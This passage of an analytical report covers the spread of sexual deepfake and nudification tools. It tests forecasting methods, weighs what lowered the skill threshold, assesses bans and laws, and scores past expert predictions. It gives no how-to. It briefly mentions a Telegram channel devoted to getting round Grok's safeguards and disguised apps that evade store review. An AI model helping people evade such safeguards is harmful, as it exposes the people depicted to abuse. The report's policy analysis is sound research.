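One way to test that approach is to hide part of the record and try to predict it. In this test, a hypothetical forecaster on 31 December 2022 knows the history of still pictures but not of video, and has to predict when unskilled people will be able to make a short sexual video of someone from one photograph.

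The halving time would have been little help, because the still-image record contained only one firm price by then, DeepNude's $50, and a rate can't be calculated from one price. The forecaster would also have had to guess how much more a clip would cost than a picture. Cui and colleagues found that one developer charged about 17 times as much in 2026. A natural guess seems to be 150 times as much, since five seconds of video at 30 frames a second is 150 pictures. With a halving time of 12.5 months, guessing 150 instead of 17 would by itself put the forecast more than three years too late.

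The step model gives a simpler method. DeepNude appeared about two years after researchers published the technique it used. The forecaster could assume that video would take equally long and count from the day of the forecast, which gives a central forecast of the end of 2024. Counting from that day was defensible because Meta had shown in September 2022 a research system that could animate a single picture.

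A range is harder, because one past delay says little about how much delays vary. Suppose that in any month a developer is equally likely to release the product, and that this unknown monthly chance is the same for pictures and video. The probability that the new delay is at most x times the old one is then

P = x ÷ (1 + x)

The median of this distribution is x = 1, or two years, as before. The 80 percent range runs from x = 1/9 to x = 9, or about three months to 18 years. That range states the uncertainty fairly but is nearly useless to a ministry. A forecaster who thinks product development is more regular than that might halve and double the two-year delay, which gives a range from the end of 2023 to the end of 2026. Calling that an 80 percent range is a judgment, because the formula gives it a probability of only 33 percent.

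Scoring the forecast requires a date for the event, which depends on what counts as making a video. If putting a face into an existing clip counts, the event had already happened by the time Hao wrote about the single-photograph website in September 2021. Other apps had already been doing the same with scenes from films and pop videos. OECD's *AI Deepfake App Enables Nonconsensual Pornography, Prompting Outcry and Deplatforming* (2021), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, also dates it to September 2021. The entry describes the videos as highly realistic, but Hao wrote that many were obviously fake, so anyone relying on the database alone would also have recorded the wrong quality.

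A stricter definition requires the software to generate new footage of the person. Some nudification sites were advertising sexual video made from a photograph by August 2024, although nobody tested the feature and some sites may have been swapping faces into existing footage. In spring 2025 the news site Indicator reported that "more and more" services could turn a single photo into a short explicit video. By early 2026, Cui and colleagues could collect thousands of such clips from one forum.

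A common way to score a forecast range is to add its width to a penalty for missing the event. For an 80 percent range, the penalty is ten months for each month between the event and the nearest end of the range. Lower scores are better.

| What counts as the event | Date | Central forecast | Score, range of 1 to 4 years | Score, range of 3 months to 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face put into an existing clip (Hao) | Mid-2021 | 42 months too late | 336 | 420 |
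| Sites advertise sexual video (Gibson and colleagues) | By August 2024 | 4 months too late | 36 | 213 |
| "More and more" services make clips (Indicator) | Spring 2025 | About 5 months too early | 36 | 213 |
| Thousands of clips on one forum (Cui and colleagues) | Early 2026 | About 14 months too early | 36 | 213 |

The forecast does well on the stricter definition but fails completely on the looser one. The failure was avoidable, because Hao's article was more than a year old by the end of 2022. Forecasters should first check whether a crude version of a capability already exists, but this test did not allow the forecaster to do so.

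The stricter event may also have happened earlier than the dates given for it, which show only that it had happened by then. A small service may have offered generated video in 2023 without any researcher noticing, in which case the narrower range would have missed. Even if that service had opened on the day of the forecast, though, the narrower range would still have been the better forecast, scoring 156 against 240 for the wider one (lower is better). None of this applies to convincing video.

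The successful forecast is modest support for the delay method, since it is a single case. The method gave the three-year window an 80 percent chance, while a forecaster who knew nothing and spread the probability evenly over the next ten years would have given it 30 percent. The success therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the delay method by about 2.7. Even that figure overstates the support, because anyone designing such a test today already knows roughly when the videos arrived. Starting the clock with the first face-swapped videos of December 2017 would have seemed equally sensible, but it would have given December 2019, a date that had already passed without the event.

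## What lowered the threshold, and whether bans raise it

The delay method measures the two years between a published technique and a product for beginners, but it doesn't explain why the delay was that long. Whether another capability would take as long, and whether a law could lengthen the delay, depends on what made the product possible and which difficulties it removed for the user.

### What each change removed

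Better methods reduced the material a user had to supply from hours of footage, or hundreds of pictures, to about 20 photographs with fine-tuning, and eventually to one. As developers took over most of the data collection, their choice of training images affected who could become a target. Ding and colleagues note that DeepNude couldn't undress men because its maker had trained it only on pictures of women.

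Cheaper hardware saved money and waiting time, but it didn't help people who couldn't operate a rented computer. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an estimate that chips used for machine learning doubled in performance per dollar about every two years. At that rate, the computing Lee rented for $552 in 2019 would have cost about $98 five years later, even with no change in face-swapping software.

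Open release spared users the cost of training a model and left its maker unable to refuse them, but users still had to install and run the model themselves. Packaging removed that step, which accounts for most of the fall in the expertise needed.

Search engines, app stores and web service providers made the products easier to find and pay for. Ding and colleagues describe an audit in which three large search engines each returned a link to a nudification service among the first 20 results. They also cite a 2026 count of 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs. The apps had earned $117 million, and the two stores took a share. Indicator examined 85 nudification websites and found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 let users sign in with a Google account. The involvement of familiar companies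 probably also reassured customers, since someone who wouldn't give card details to an anonymous website may be happy to pay through their phone.

Reselling access to existing models lowered the skill needed to open such a site, because new operators had to find customers but did not need to know machine learning. It also makes closures less effective, because a model can keep serving other sites after one shuts down.

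### How much each cause mattered

A rough way to weigh these causes is to imagine each one missing in turn and ask whether an unskilled person could still have made a recognisable fake photograph in 2019.

The hardware improvements of the previous two years weren't necessary for DeepNude to lower the skill threshold, because a machine half as fast would have needed only about a minute to run it. Open-weight image models weren't necessary either, because DeepNude's maker trained his own network. He did rely on a published method, which a programmer with two years' study of AI would have been unlikely to invent. Packaging was clearly necessary, because the method had been public since 2017 and, until it was packaged, only people who could program had been able to use it. Advertising and app stores mainly explain how many people used such tools later.

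Video differed because the packaged tool came before a method that was easy enough for beginners. FakeApp packaged face swapping in January 2018, but beginners still struggled with the demands of its underlying method. Hardware and open weights also mattered more for video, at least to people making clips at home.

Nobody can assign each cause a percentage of the drop in required skill, because the causes multiply each other. Almost no unskilled people use a good method that nobody has packaged, or a package built on a method that is too demanding for them. The last obstacle was packaging for photographs and the method for video.

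### More people reach a given level, and the richest go higher

Pilz and colleagues explain how falling costs spread a capability. They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets per dollar spent on training compute. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, more people can afford to train a model to a given performance (the **access effect**), and anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model than before (the **performance effect**). The best-funded developers therefore tend to reach new capabilities first and keep a lead, while older capabilities spread to people with less money.

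The access effect can be very large. Training a program to classify pictures with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite. The cost fell at least 200-fold, or about 7.6 halvings in four years. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, hardware explains two of those halvings, so better methods and engineering probably explain most of the rest. Improvements in method also tended to come as separate innovations, which fits the step model better than the smooth one.

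For simplicity, Pilz and colleagues assume that people can use only the models they train themselves. Hardly anyone who made sexual fakes trained their own model, so access spread much faster than falling training costs alone would have allowed. The access effect still matters for suppliers, because as training gets cheaper, more people can afford to build a nudification model, and it becomes more likely that at least one of them wants to.

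In this case, small developers came before the best-funded ones. A hobbyist made the first face swaps, and one programmer's small team sold DeepNude, years before a company as rich as xAI offered a general image editor that could do something similar. Pilz and colleagues allow for such exceptions, since some dangerous capabilities need little computing power.

Pilz and colleagues also describe performance ceilings, beyond which a better model no longer helps with a task, so the leading developers' advantage shrinks as others catch up. Sexual fakes have a low ceiling, because a picture only has to be recognisable to humiliate someone. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their advantage for defence, for example by detecting disinformation automatically. Detection would help less with fakes that humiliate without deceiving anyone.

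### Shrinking language models

Puri measured a faster change in language models, which produce text. He took scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six tests of reasoning, mathematics and other skills. The model size needed for an average score of 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year, halving about every 3.6 months.

"Size needed" here means the 25th percentile of size among the models that reached the score, so some successful models were smaller. This measure can fall just because people upload many variants of one small model. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned their models to the tests, and that a high score doesn't guarantee a useful model.

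The tenfold figure doesn't apply to images. A model's size determines which computers can run it, and the popular image and video models grew over these years. The newer models did far more than DeepNude's small network, so the size needed to match DeepNude's picture quality may well have fallen, but there is no comparable measurement.

The closest figure for images that Pilz and colleagues cite is for classifiers, which recognise pictures instead of making them. The computing needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold fall in a year and a quarter of Puri's figure. The text result is therefore a guide to the direction of change in image generation, but not to its speed. For someone using a website on a phone, the size of the model affects only the price.

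### Learning from other users

People could also learn from each other without waiting for a product. For *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) collected 282,154 comments from a long-running discussion on an anonymous imageboard and 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit, from June to November 2025. They trained a program to label each imageboard comment by what its writer was doing. Only 1.3 percent of the comments came from people acting as teachers, who answered questions or shared instructions. Yet of the 71 named users who first appeared in another role and later began posting fakes, 40 had interacted with a teacher beforehand.

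Without a comparison group, that 56 percent is weaker evidence that teaching made a difference. If half of the named users who never posted a fake had also dealt with a teacher, the teaching may have made little difference. People who have already decided to learn will also look for a teacher. And named users wrote only about 4 percent of the comments, so the anonymous users who wrote the rest may have learned differently.

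There is better evidence that members wanted to make fakes themselves, since three-quarters of the requests for resources were for tools that would let them do so. Members also reposted the same written instructions whenever a new discussion opened, so one person's explanation could keep helping beginners after that person had left.

### Closing forums and withdrawing software

Reddit closed the original deepfakes forum in February 2018, when it had more than 90,000 subscribers. Beginners lost the easiest place to find software and free help, but the gap was short for committed members. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) notes that MrDeepFakes opened only a week later. The new site eventually had more than 650,000 users. Some of Reddit's subscribers must have lost interest, but there is no count of them.

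DeepNude's makers withdrew the app in June 2019 and stopped selling it. It already had more than 95,000 active users, according to Ding and colleagues, and the makers couldn't take back copies on people's computers. The withdrawal made the app harder to get for people who hadn't downloaded it and didn't know where to find a copy, but this probably held them back for a year at most, since the Telegram bot of 2020 was easier to use. Puri writes that clones of DeepNude still contribute to sexual extortion. The news coverage may also have attracted users. Medeiros and colleagues cite research showing that activity on technical forums jumped after reports about such tools.

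In spring 2025, the large model-sharing site that Hawkins and colleagues had studied banned models of real people. Ding and colleagues report that users saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to another site. That is about 15 percent of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, though other copies may survive in private collections.

In July 2025, one imageboard user complained that they hadn't been able to find models of two celebrities since the ban. So for people who couldn't train a model themselves, faking some celebrities got harder for at least a couple of months. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that the ban pushed sharing onto the imageboard, where mentions of such resources rose in July and August. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so the data don't show how common those mentions were before it.

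### New laws and the end of MrDeepFakes

The main American federal law is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It makes publishing sexual images of someone without consent a crime, whether the images are real or computer-made. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. Medeiros and colleagues note that the Act doesn't cover people who teach others to make fakes, advertise the tools or request a fake. Some forum members knew this.

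Some state laws go further. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 states and found that most target individuals who make, request or share the images. Only five explicitly target technology companies or their products. Arkansas, for example, lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards. In May 2026 Minnesota forbade anyone who controls a website or app to let users nudify a picture with it.

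Britain's Online Safety Act requires websites to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content. The regulator, Ofcom, wanted the first assessments by 16 March 2025 and later fined the imageboard's operator.

MrDeepFakes closed in early May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. According to the site's notice, it closed because it had lost data and a service provider had permanently withdrawn. Nobody has confirmed that the Act caused the closure. The closure removed the largest market for commissioned fake videos, along with years of advice for people making their own.

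Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether the vote and the closure together reduced activity elsewhere. They followed the imageboard's section for sexual requests and two sites they don't name, called A and B here, from November 2024 to September 2025. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the imageboard section, 86.1 percent asked for a fake.

The researchers needed an estimate of what would have happened without the vote and the closure. They built one from other kinds of pornography on the same site, using a method called synthetic control. It takes a weighted average of the other sections, with the weights chosen so that the average follows the fakes section as closely as possible before 28 April 2025, the day of the House vote. The estimated effect in week t is then

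effect(t) = Y(t) − Σ wⱼXⱼ(t)

where Y is the number of posts in the fakes section, Xⱼ is the number in comparison section j, and the weights wⱼ are never negative and add up to 1. If the vote and the closure had suppressed fakes, the effect would be negative.

To test whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section, treating it as the affected one. If the fakes section departs from its estimate more than any of the other 26 sections, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

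| Section | What they counted | Average weekly change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes | Posts | +737.1 | 0.037 |
| Site A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 0.037 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 0.020 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 0.018 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 0.535 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 0.167 |
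| Imageboard, requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 0.100 |

The only fall was in celebrity posts on site B, and it could easily be due to chance. Some users there may also have stopped using that label. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the vote and the closure moved activity between sites without reducing it.

The increases are real, but their cause is uncertain. Posting on site A began to diverge from its comparison in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote and close to the British deadline, so the study can't separate the effects of the two laws. The imageboard was offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote, which makes its baseline less reliable. With only ten sections to compare, the lowest possible p-value for the imageboard was 0.100, however large the change.

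Migration from MrDeepFakes also seems too small to explain the rise. That site's 48,734 posts over about seven years average roughly 130 a week, while site A alone gained 737. MrDeepFakes may have been much busier than its average by the end, but probably not busy enough to account for the rise.

A more likely explanation is that image and video generators were improving. Better generators would increase posting in a fakes section but have little effect on a section of ordinary photographs, so posting in the two would have diverged even without a law. The same growth could also hide a modest deterrent effect, if posting would have risen even faster without the vote. The study therefore rules out a collapse in activity on these sites, but it is only weak evidence that the law made matters worse.

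The study also tested the effect of announcing a law more than the effect of enforcing it. The 48-hour removal rule began months after the data ended, and the researchers saw no sign that anyone was taking posts down. It is still unknown whether prosecutions or fast removal would deter people.

### Grok, Apple and the European Union

The restrictions on Grok are the clearest case of the threshold rising again. xAI ran the model on its own machines, so it could change what every user got at once. In January 2026 it first limited access to paying users, but this did little because free users could still reach the same model through Grok's website, its phone app and other parts of X, as Ding and colleagues explain. After xAI added safeguards five days later, someone who wanted to put a fake image of a woman undressed in the comments under her post had to find another tool and upload the picture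 themselves.

More determined people had other options. Thousands had joined a Telegram channel devoted to getting round Grok's safeguards. Grok made up 12.9 percent of mentions of models on the imageboard between June and November 2025, before most of the public had heard of the problem. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's data on requests end on 1 April, so it is unclear how well the safeguards held after that.

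App stores have less control, because the model runs on somebody else's server. Apple had already prohibited nudification apps when it extended its developer rules on 16 October 2026. Apps that host users' content must now actively prevent and remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, and developers who hide an app's real purpose until Apple has approved it can lose their accounts (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*). The software developer Michael Tsai (2026) argues in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* that reviewers can't stop this kind of deception and can only punish it afterwards.

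An investigation published two weeks later supports Tsai. The research group AI Forensics traced 444 apps that posed as everyday tools but showed some users a service for making sexual fakes. On 11 September, 27 were still in Google's store and 21 in Apple's (林, 2026, *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*). Apple said the apps had followed its rules during review and that the developers had changed the content afterwards. It removed 19 after journalists sent it the web addresses involved.

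Those removals made the apps harder to find for people who look only in an app store, but perhaps not for long. The network had at times published dozens of new apps a week, so it could have replaced 19 within days. Closing developers' accounts may slow the network more, but it can also hurt honest developers. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's app review, complains that Apple closes accounts without telling developers which app broke which rule.

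The European Union's ban is broader. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited selling, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban also covers general image tools that lack adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026).

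It is too early to measure the ban's effect. It will probably work best on companies with European revenue to lose, which include the makers of the large chatbots and the firms that host, advertise and collect payment for smaller services. It will be harder to enforce against an anonymous operator abroad, and harder still against somebody running a downloaded model at home. There may also be disputes over the word "realistic", since a crude fake can show a recognisable person without looking real.

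### The case that friction still works

Nearly all the evidence that bans fail comes from people who post on forums about sexual fakes. They are the people most likely to follow a community to a new site or learn a new program. The data doesn't include someone who makes a single fake nude of a colleague, on impulse, after seeing an advertisement for the tool. The best argument for bans is that they deter these casual users.

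The slow spread of fake photographs after DeepNude gives some support to the idea that bans can reduce use. If the photographs spread slowly because the tools were obscure, making the tools obscure again should reduce use now, though people can't forget that such tools exist.

Casual users who lose their app also have poor alternatives, because asking strangers for help usually gets them nothing. Medeiros and colleagues found 17,702 requests for fakes on the imageboard, of which other members fulfilled only 62, or 0.4 percent. That figure is almost certainly too low, because their program often missed labels, and Cui and colleagues found a much higher rate on a similar forum. But 58 percent of the imageboard requests got no response.

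Small incentives also affect how widely the services spread. On Reddit, two-thirds of the users who mentioned a commercial nudification app also posted a referral link, which typically earned them free credits if others signed up. In October 2025, the most-mentioned app changed its terms so that it could cancel rewards and remove credits, and mentions of it fell sharply. Mentions measure promotion rather than use, and some users recommended other apps instead. Still, this small change in terms reduced promotion on the forums, which a new federal law had not visibly done.

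A ban could deter many users and still look like a failure. Suppose, as an invented example, that 900 casual users make one fake each and 100 committed users make 100 each, for a total of 10,900. After a ban, half of the casual users stop, but only five of the committed ones do. The number of people making fakes falls by 46 percent, from 1,000 to 545, but the number of fakes falls by only 9 percent, to 9,950. A researcher counting posts would see little change, even though the ban had stopped 450 casual users, each of whom might have targeted someone they knew.

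Advertising weakens this argument because it brings the tool to people who would never have searched for it. AI Forensics has identified more than 84,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms since January 2026 that matched the disguised network's pattern. Meta says it has acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising. If the operators can keep opening new accounts, a ban on the apps does little to hinder the people it would otherwise be most likely to deter.

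The EU ban makes it possible to test whether friction deters casual users. Researchers could ask adults inside and outside the EU every few months whether they have made a sexual fake of someone they know, using a method that hides individual answers. If friction does deter casual users, the share who say yes should fall in the EU relative to similar countries, even if the forums stay as busy as before.

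## Scoring the forecasts people made

The forecaster who predicted video from the end of 2022 was hypothetical, but real people made public predictions about deepfakes from January 2018 onward. They predicted four things: how good the fakes would look, who would be able to make them, how people would use them, and how they would affect society. Someone could be right about one and badly wrong about another.

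Scoring is easiest when a prediction gives an event, a date and a probability. Metaculus, a website whose members estimate the chances of future events, scores answers to yes-or-no questions with the formula

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the answer that turned out to be true. Complete confidence in the right answer earns 100, and a forecast of 50 percent earns 0. Someone who gave the truth only a 10 percent chance gets −232. The site averages the score over the time a question is open.

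Most people who made predictions about deepfakes gave no probability, so the verdicts below are in words. A prediction is "too vague" if two fair readers who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether it came true.

### Who would be able to make fakes

In January 2018 FakeApp's developer said that users should eventually be able to choose a video, download a trained network for someone's face from a public library, and swap the faces "with the press of one button", The Next Web reported. The developer set no date, but the aim is specific enough to check. The single-photograph website that Hao described in 2021 came close to it about three and a half years later. A public library also appeared when people began sharing thousands of celebrity models in late 2022, but by then many services could work from one photograph of anyone.

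The media-forensics researcher Luisa Verdoliva doubted in June 2018 that novices could make a convincing video, and she was right until at least the end of 2021. But her doubt was only about video, and DeepNude, which made fake nude photographs, went on sale a year later. Poynter wrote on 13 June 2019 that deepfakes were still hard to make. That was also correct for video, but DeepNude's website opened ten days later.

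In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) made the best-argued prediction about access. They called the technology "sure to diffuse rapidly" and expected user-friendly tools to appear, as had happened with photo editing and with attacks that knock websites offline. They reasoned from a claim by Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum that dangerous technologies spread unless they need something scarce that somebody can guard, such as plutonium. Deepfakes mainly required knowledge, which academics were publishing and companies had reasons to sell.

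The forecast was right, and mostly for the right reason, since published methods and their packaging into software were the main causes of the fall in skill needed. "Rapidly" is hard to score, because FakeApp took weeks to appear and video made from one photograph took years. The argument also left out a scarce input, because face swapping then needed hundreds of pictures of the victim.

A few months earlier, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) had considered threats that were already possible or might plausibly emerge within five years. They expected AI to let more people carry out attacks that once took expertise. This describes the history of sexual fakes well, but their example was a self-aiming rifle that gives an unskilled person an expert's ability. They also thought the crackdown by Reddit and other sites had probably slowed the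 spread of deepfake tools "at least somewhat", especially among less sophisticated users. That may be true, but almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

### Flawless fakes

Hao Li, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California and a well-known maker of deepfakes, said on television on 20 September 2019 that "perfectly real" fake videos were six to 12 months away. According to Business Insider, he had previously expected them to take a few years. WBUR (2019) gave his earlier estimate as two to three years and reported the new one more cautiously, as how soon the technology "could" be perfected. That wording can hardly be wrong, whereas the firm version sets a window from March to September 2020.

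Whether Li missed that window by months or by years depends on what "perfectly real" means:

- If a fake only has to get past several public detection tools, the Tom Cruise clips managed that in early 2021, about five months late.
- If ordinary viewers have to be unable to tell, a deepfake researcher writing in Fortune (2025) thought synthetic media had reached that point by December 2025, five years late. Even that is debatable, since the viewers whom Xue and colleagues tested on videos from late 2025 were right 62.5 percent of the time.
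- If no method of analysing the file may work reliably, Li's prediction may still not have come true. Traders on the prediction market in Manifold's *Fully indistinguishable fast human deepfakes before 2030?* put the chance of that by the end of the decade at 68 percent.

Li's older estimate was the better one by either of the last two standards. He told CNBC that he had changed his mind partly because of Zao, a popular Chinese app that let people put themselves into videos. He seems to have inferred from the app's ease of use that the best fakes were about to become perfect. Zao was strong evidence that a company could package face swapping for beginners, but much weaker evidence of how soon the best fakes would be perfect.

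Futurism went further than Li and expected everyday internet users to have access to perfect deepfakes before the November 2020 US election. This was clearly wrong. In May 2020, three doctoral researchers still couldn't make a truly realistic face swap on consumer hardware.

### Elections and the two-million-view bet

The prediction with the firmest terms was about politics. In June 2018 Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale and one of Brundage's co-authors, bet cocktails that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world by the end of the year. The video had to get more than two million views before anyone debunked it, according to Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections?* (2018). In *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018), Tim Hwang, who later wrote the NATO primer, said there seemed to be an obvious financial interest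 in using the technology this way, and asked, "why haven't we seen it yet?"

No video is on record as having met the terms, although a manipulated video could draw enough views. In 2019 a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, got more than three million views after a simple edit made her speech sound slurred. A propagandist who can do that has little reason to train a neural network, and Hwang later gave this as one reason for the absence of political deepfakes. CSIS's *Trust Your Eyes?* describes a worse case from India, where eight people died in riots after a Pakistani child-safety film circulated as footage of real kidnappings.

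Fears about deepfakes then shifted to the 2020 election. Hany Farid, a forensics expert at Berkeley, told Valley News that people making synthetic video outnumbered those trying to detect it by 100 to 1, and said, "We are outgunned." The article added that researchers thought it was only a matter of time before somebody used such videos for maximum damage, perhaps on the eve of the vote. Farid's ratio described 2019 and was not a forecast. The researchers' expectation is too vague to score because "only a matter of time" sets no deadline. Anyone who took it as a warning about November 2020 was wrong, since no deepfake upended that election.

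Experts quoted in GigaLaw's *Deepfake Videos Pose Threat to 2020 Election, Security Researchers Warn* thought deepfakes were likely to pose a grave threat unless news organisations adopted strict policies. If nothing happens after such a warning, its supporters can say that the press was careful. To score the warning, we would have to know what would have happened if the press had been careless.

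Metaculus asked three questions with definite answers. *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate* was a narrower version of Crootof's bet. The two later questions were *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022) and *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023).

| Question | Forecasters | Final forecast | Outcome | Score | Equivalent steady forecast |
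|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of a national US candidate gets two million views in 2018 | 81 | 20% | No | 63.2 | 23% |
| Damaging deepfake makes a major front page in 2023 | 211 | 75% | Yes | 30.8 | 62% |
| Politician in a G20 country blames an election loss on a deepfake before 2025 | 187 | 1% | No | −51.7 | 65% |

The last column gives the constant probability of "yes" that would have earned the same score. For the third question, it is far higher than the final forecast of 1 percent. That forecast was easy to get right because the question closed on the last day of the period, when there was almost no time left for the event to happen. The score of −51.7 corresponds to a constant probability of "no" of 2^(−1.517), or 0.35. Over the question's life, the crowd did about as badly as someone who had said throughout that there was a 65 percent chance of a politician making this claim.

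The average of the three scores is 14.1, which corresponds to giving the true answer a 55 percent chance each time, barely better than a coin toss. Three questions are too few to judge the site's forecasters, but their record gives little reason to think a crowd would have predicted the effects of deepfakes much better than individual experts did.

### The claim that detection would contain crude fakes

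Hwang was one of the more sceptical forecasters in 2020. He thought the danger to politics was narrower than people feared, and the election that November supported his view. He also correctly predicted that simple fakes would become easier to make, but he expected this to matter less over time.

Hwang reasoned that a popular app's fakes end up online in large numbers, and researchers can use them to train a program that recognises the app's output. The more people use a tool, the easier its fakes should be to detect. In his NATO primer, he expected the threat from common face swaps to shrink as they spread. He thought the bigger threat would come from sophisticated groups that built their own models and held a fake back until a crucial moment. He made the same argument in his second report of 2020, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, writing that crude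 fakes would get easier to make but could probably be "kept largely at bay" through detection.

This was wrong for sexual fakes. By the winter of 2025–26, websites for making them averaged about 40 million visitors a month. The argument holds only if identifying a fake ends the harm, but software that confirms a nude is fake does little for a woman whose classmates are passing it round. The argument also requires a website's owner to want the fakes removed, and MrDeepFakes existed to host them.

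Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* describes an earlier exchange in which Hwang expected action by the major platforms to confine deepfakes to sites with too few users to have much effect. The Russia specialist Keir Giles also played down the threat, calling deepfakes the "dog that never barked" because the public already expected them. Both were thinking of disinformation, and they were right about the 2020 election. But in January 2026 one of the largest social networks was itself producing millions of sexualised images of women.

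Hwang also wrote that lack of data would limit whom a deepfake could persuasively show. This remained a fair description of convincing video for a while, but it was already out of date for photographs when he wrote it in May 2020, because DeepNude had needed only one picture eleven months earlier.

### Verdicts

| Date | Prediction | Subject | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2018 | Face swaps at the press of one button (FakeApp's developer) | Access | Right, with no date |
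| Feb 2018 | More people able to carry out attacks that took expertise (Brundage and colleagues) | Access | Right, with no numbers |
| June 2018 | Novices unlikely to make a convincing video (Verdoliva) | Access | Right until at least the end of 2021 |
| June 2018 | Deepfake disrupts a campaign by the end of the year (Crootof) | Social effect | Wrong |
| July 2018 | Rapid spread to unsophisticated users (Chesney and Citron) | Access | Right, though "rapid" is vague |
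| July 2018 | Spread "far beyond the porn context" (Chesney and Citron) | Use | Right about new uses, silent on their share |
| 2019 | Damaging political deepfake "only a matter of time" (Valley News) | Social effect | Too vague |
| Aug 2019 | Grave threat in 2020 unless the press is careful (GigaLaw) | Social effect | Impossible to test |
| Sept 2019 | Flawless video in six to 12 months (Li) | Quality | Wrong by five months or by years |
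| Sept 2019 | Flawless fakes in ordinary users' hands by November 2020 (Futurism) | Access | Wrong |
| May 2020 | Simple fakes get easier (Hwang) | Access | Right, with no date |
| May 2020 | Detection reduces the threat from simple fakes (Hwang) | Social effect | Wrong for sexual fakes |
| May 2020 | Tailored fakes by skilled groups are the bigger threat (Hwang) | Social effect | Wrong for sexual fakes, unclear for politics |

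Nearly everyone who predicted easier access got the direction right. The three predictions with a firm deadline, from Crootof, Li and Futurism, all failed because they were too early. Forecasters who were vague about timing didn't necessarily understand the technology better. An undated prediction that fakes will get easier to make can't be proved wrong, because it may still come true, so a simple count of correct predictions favors people who leave out the date.

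People expected flawless videos and election scandals too soon, but were slow to see that a private person with only a few photographs online could become a target. Political deepfakes and perfect video were probably easier to imagine as imminent because they were more dramatic.

### Whether elections drew attention from sexual abuse

Forecasters knew about the sexual abuse. Chesney and Citron list exploitation first among the harms. In February 2020 the US Government Accountability Office told Congress that the technology was widely available at low cost and that people had so far mainly used it for non-consensual pornography. The production company that made Reuters' experimental deepfake estimated that around 10,000 deepfakes were online, most of them adult material (Digiday, *Reuters created a deepfake video to train its journalists against fake news*).

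Both papers used the harm already being done to people as evidence of a future harm to others. Brundage and colleagues called the realism of some sexual deepfakes "an early sign" that people might stop trusting video, and illustrated the danger with a scenario about a fake of a head of state. The contents page of Chesney and Citron's draft has two headings for harm to individuals and organisations and nine for harm to society, including elections, diplomacy and national security.

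The forecasting sites show the same pattern. Neither the three Metaculus questions above nor Manifold's *Will there be a major deepfake scandal* concerns sexual fakes. Traders on the Manifold question at one point gave a 26 percent chance of such a scandal in the 2024 presidential campaign. Manifold's *Instant deepfakes of anyone (doing anything) by the end of 2027?* comes closest to measuring a skill threshold. It allows up to 50 sample pictures, $100, one hour and the best of ten attempts, and traders have put the chance at 81 percent. But a tool that refuses to make sexual images still counts as a success, so a school could learn nothing about nudification from a "yes". These questions came from a search that may have missed a better one.

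The defences that Hwang described in 2020 were also mostly suited to countering deception. Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft had backed a public competition to detect deepfakes, the American military was paying for forensic research, and the main social networks had written rules against deepfakes used for disinformation. Little of this would help someone whose harassers openly say the picture is fake.

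Elections got a larger share of the forecasting than the existing uses of deepfakes justified. It is harder to show that sexual abuse would have got more attention without the election warnings. Hwang was writing for a NATO centre concerned with propaganda, which was very unlikely to pay for a study of schoolboys making fake nude images of classmates. Fear for democracy may also have led officials to read about a problem they would otherwise have ignored. According to Digiday, searches for the word "deepfake" peaked in February 2018, when the news was about Reddit and pornography, so the public at least had heard about the abuse before the election warnings began.

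### A simple rule at three dates

These experts should have done better than a rule that anyone could apply to public data. One such rule is to assume that people will keep using deepfakes mainly as they do now, and that nothing new and dramatic will happen. The rule also assumes that once researchers have shown a new method, a tool for beginners will take as long to arrive as the last one did, counting from the day of the forecast.

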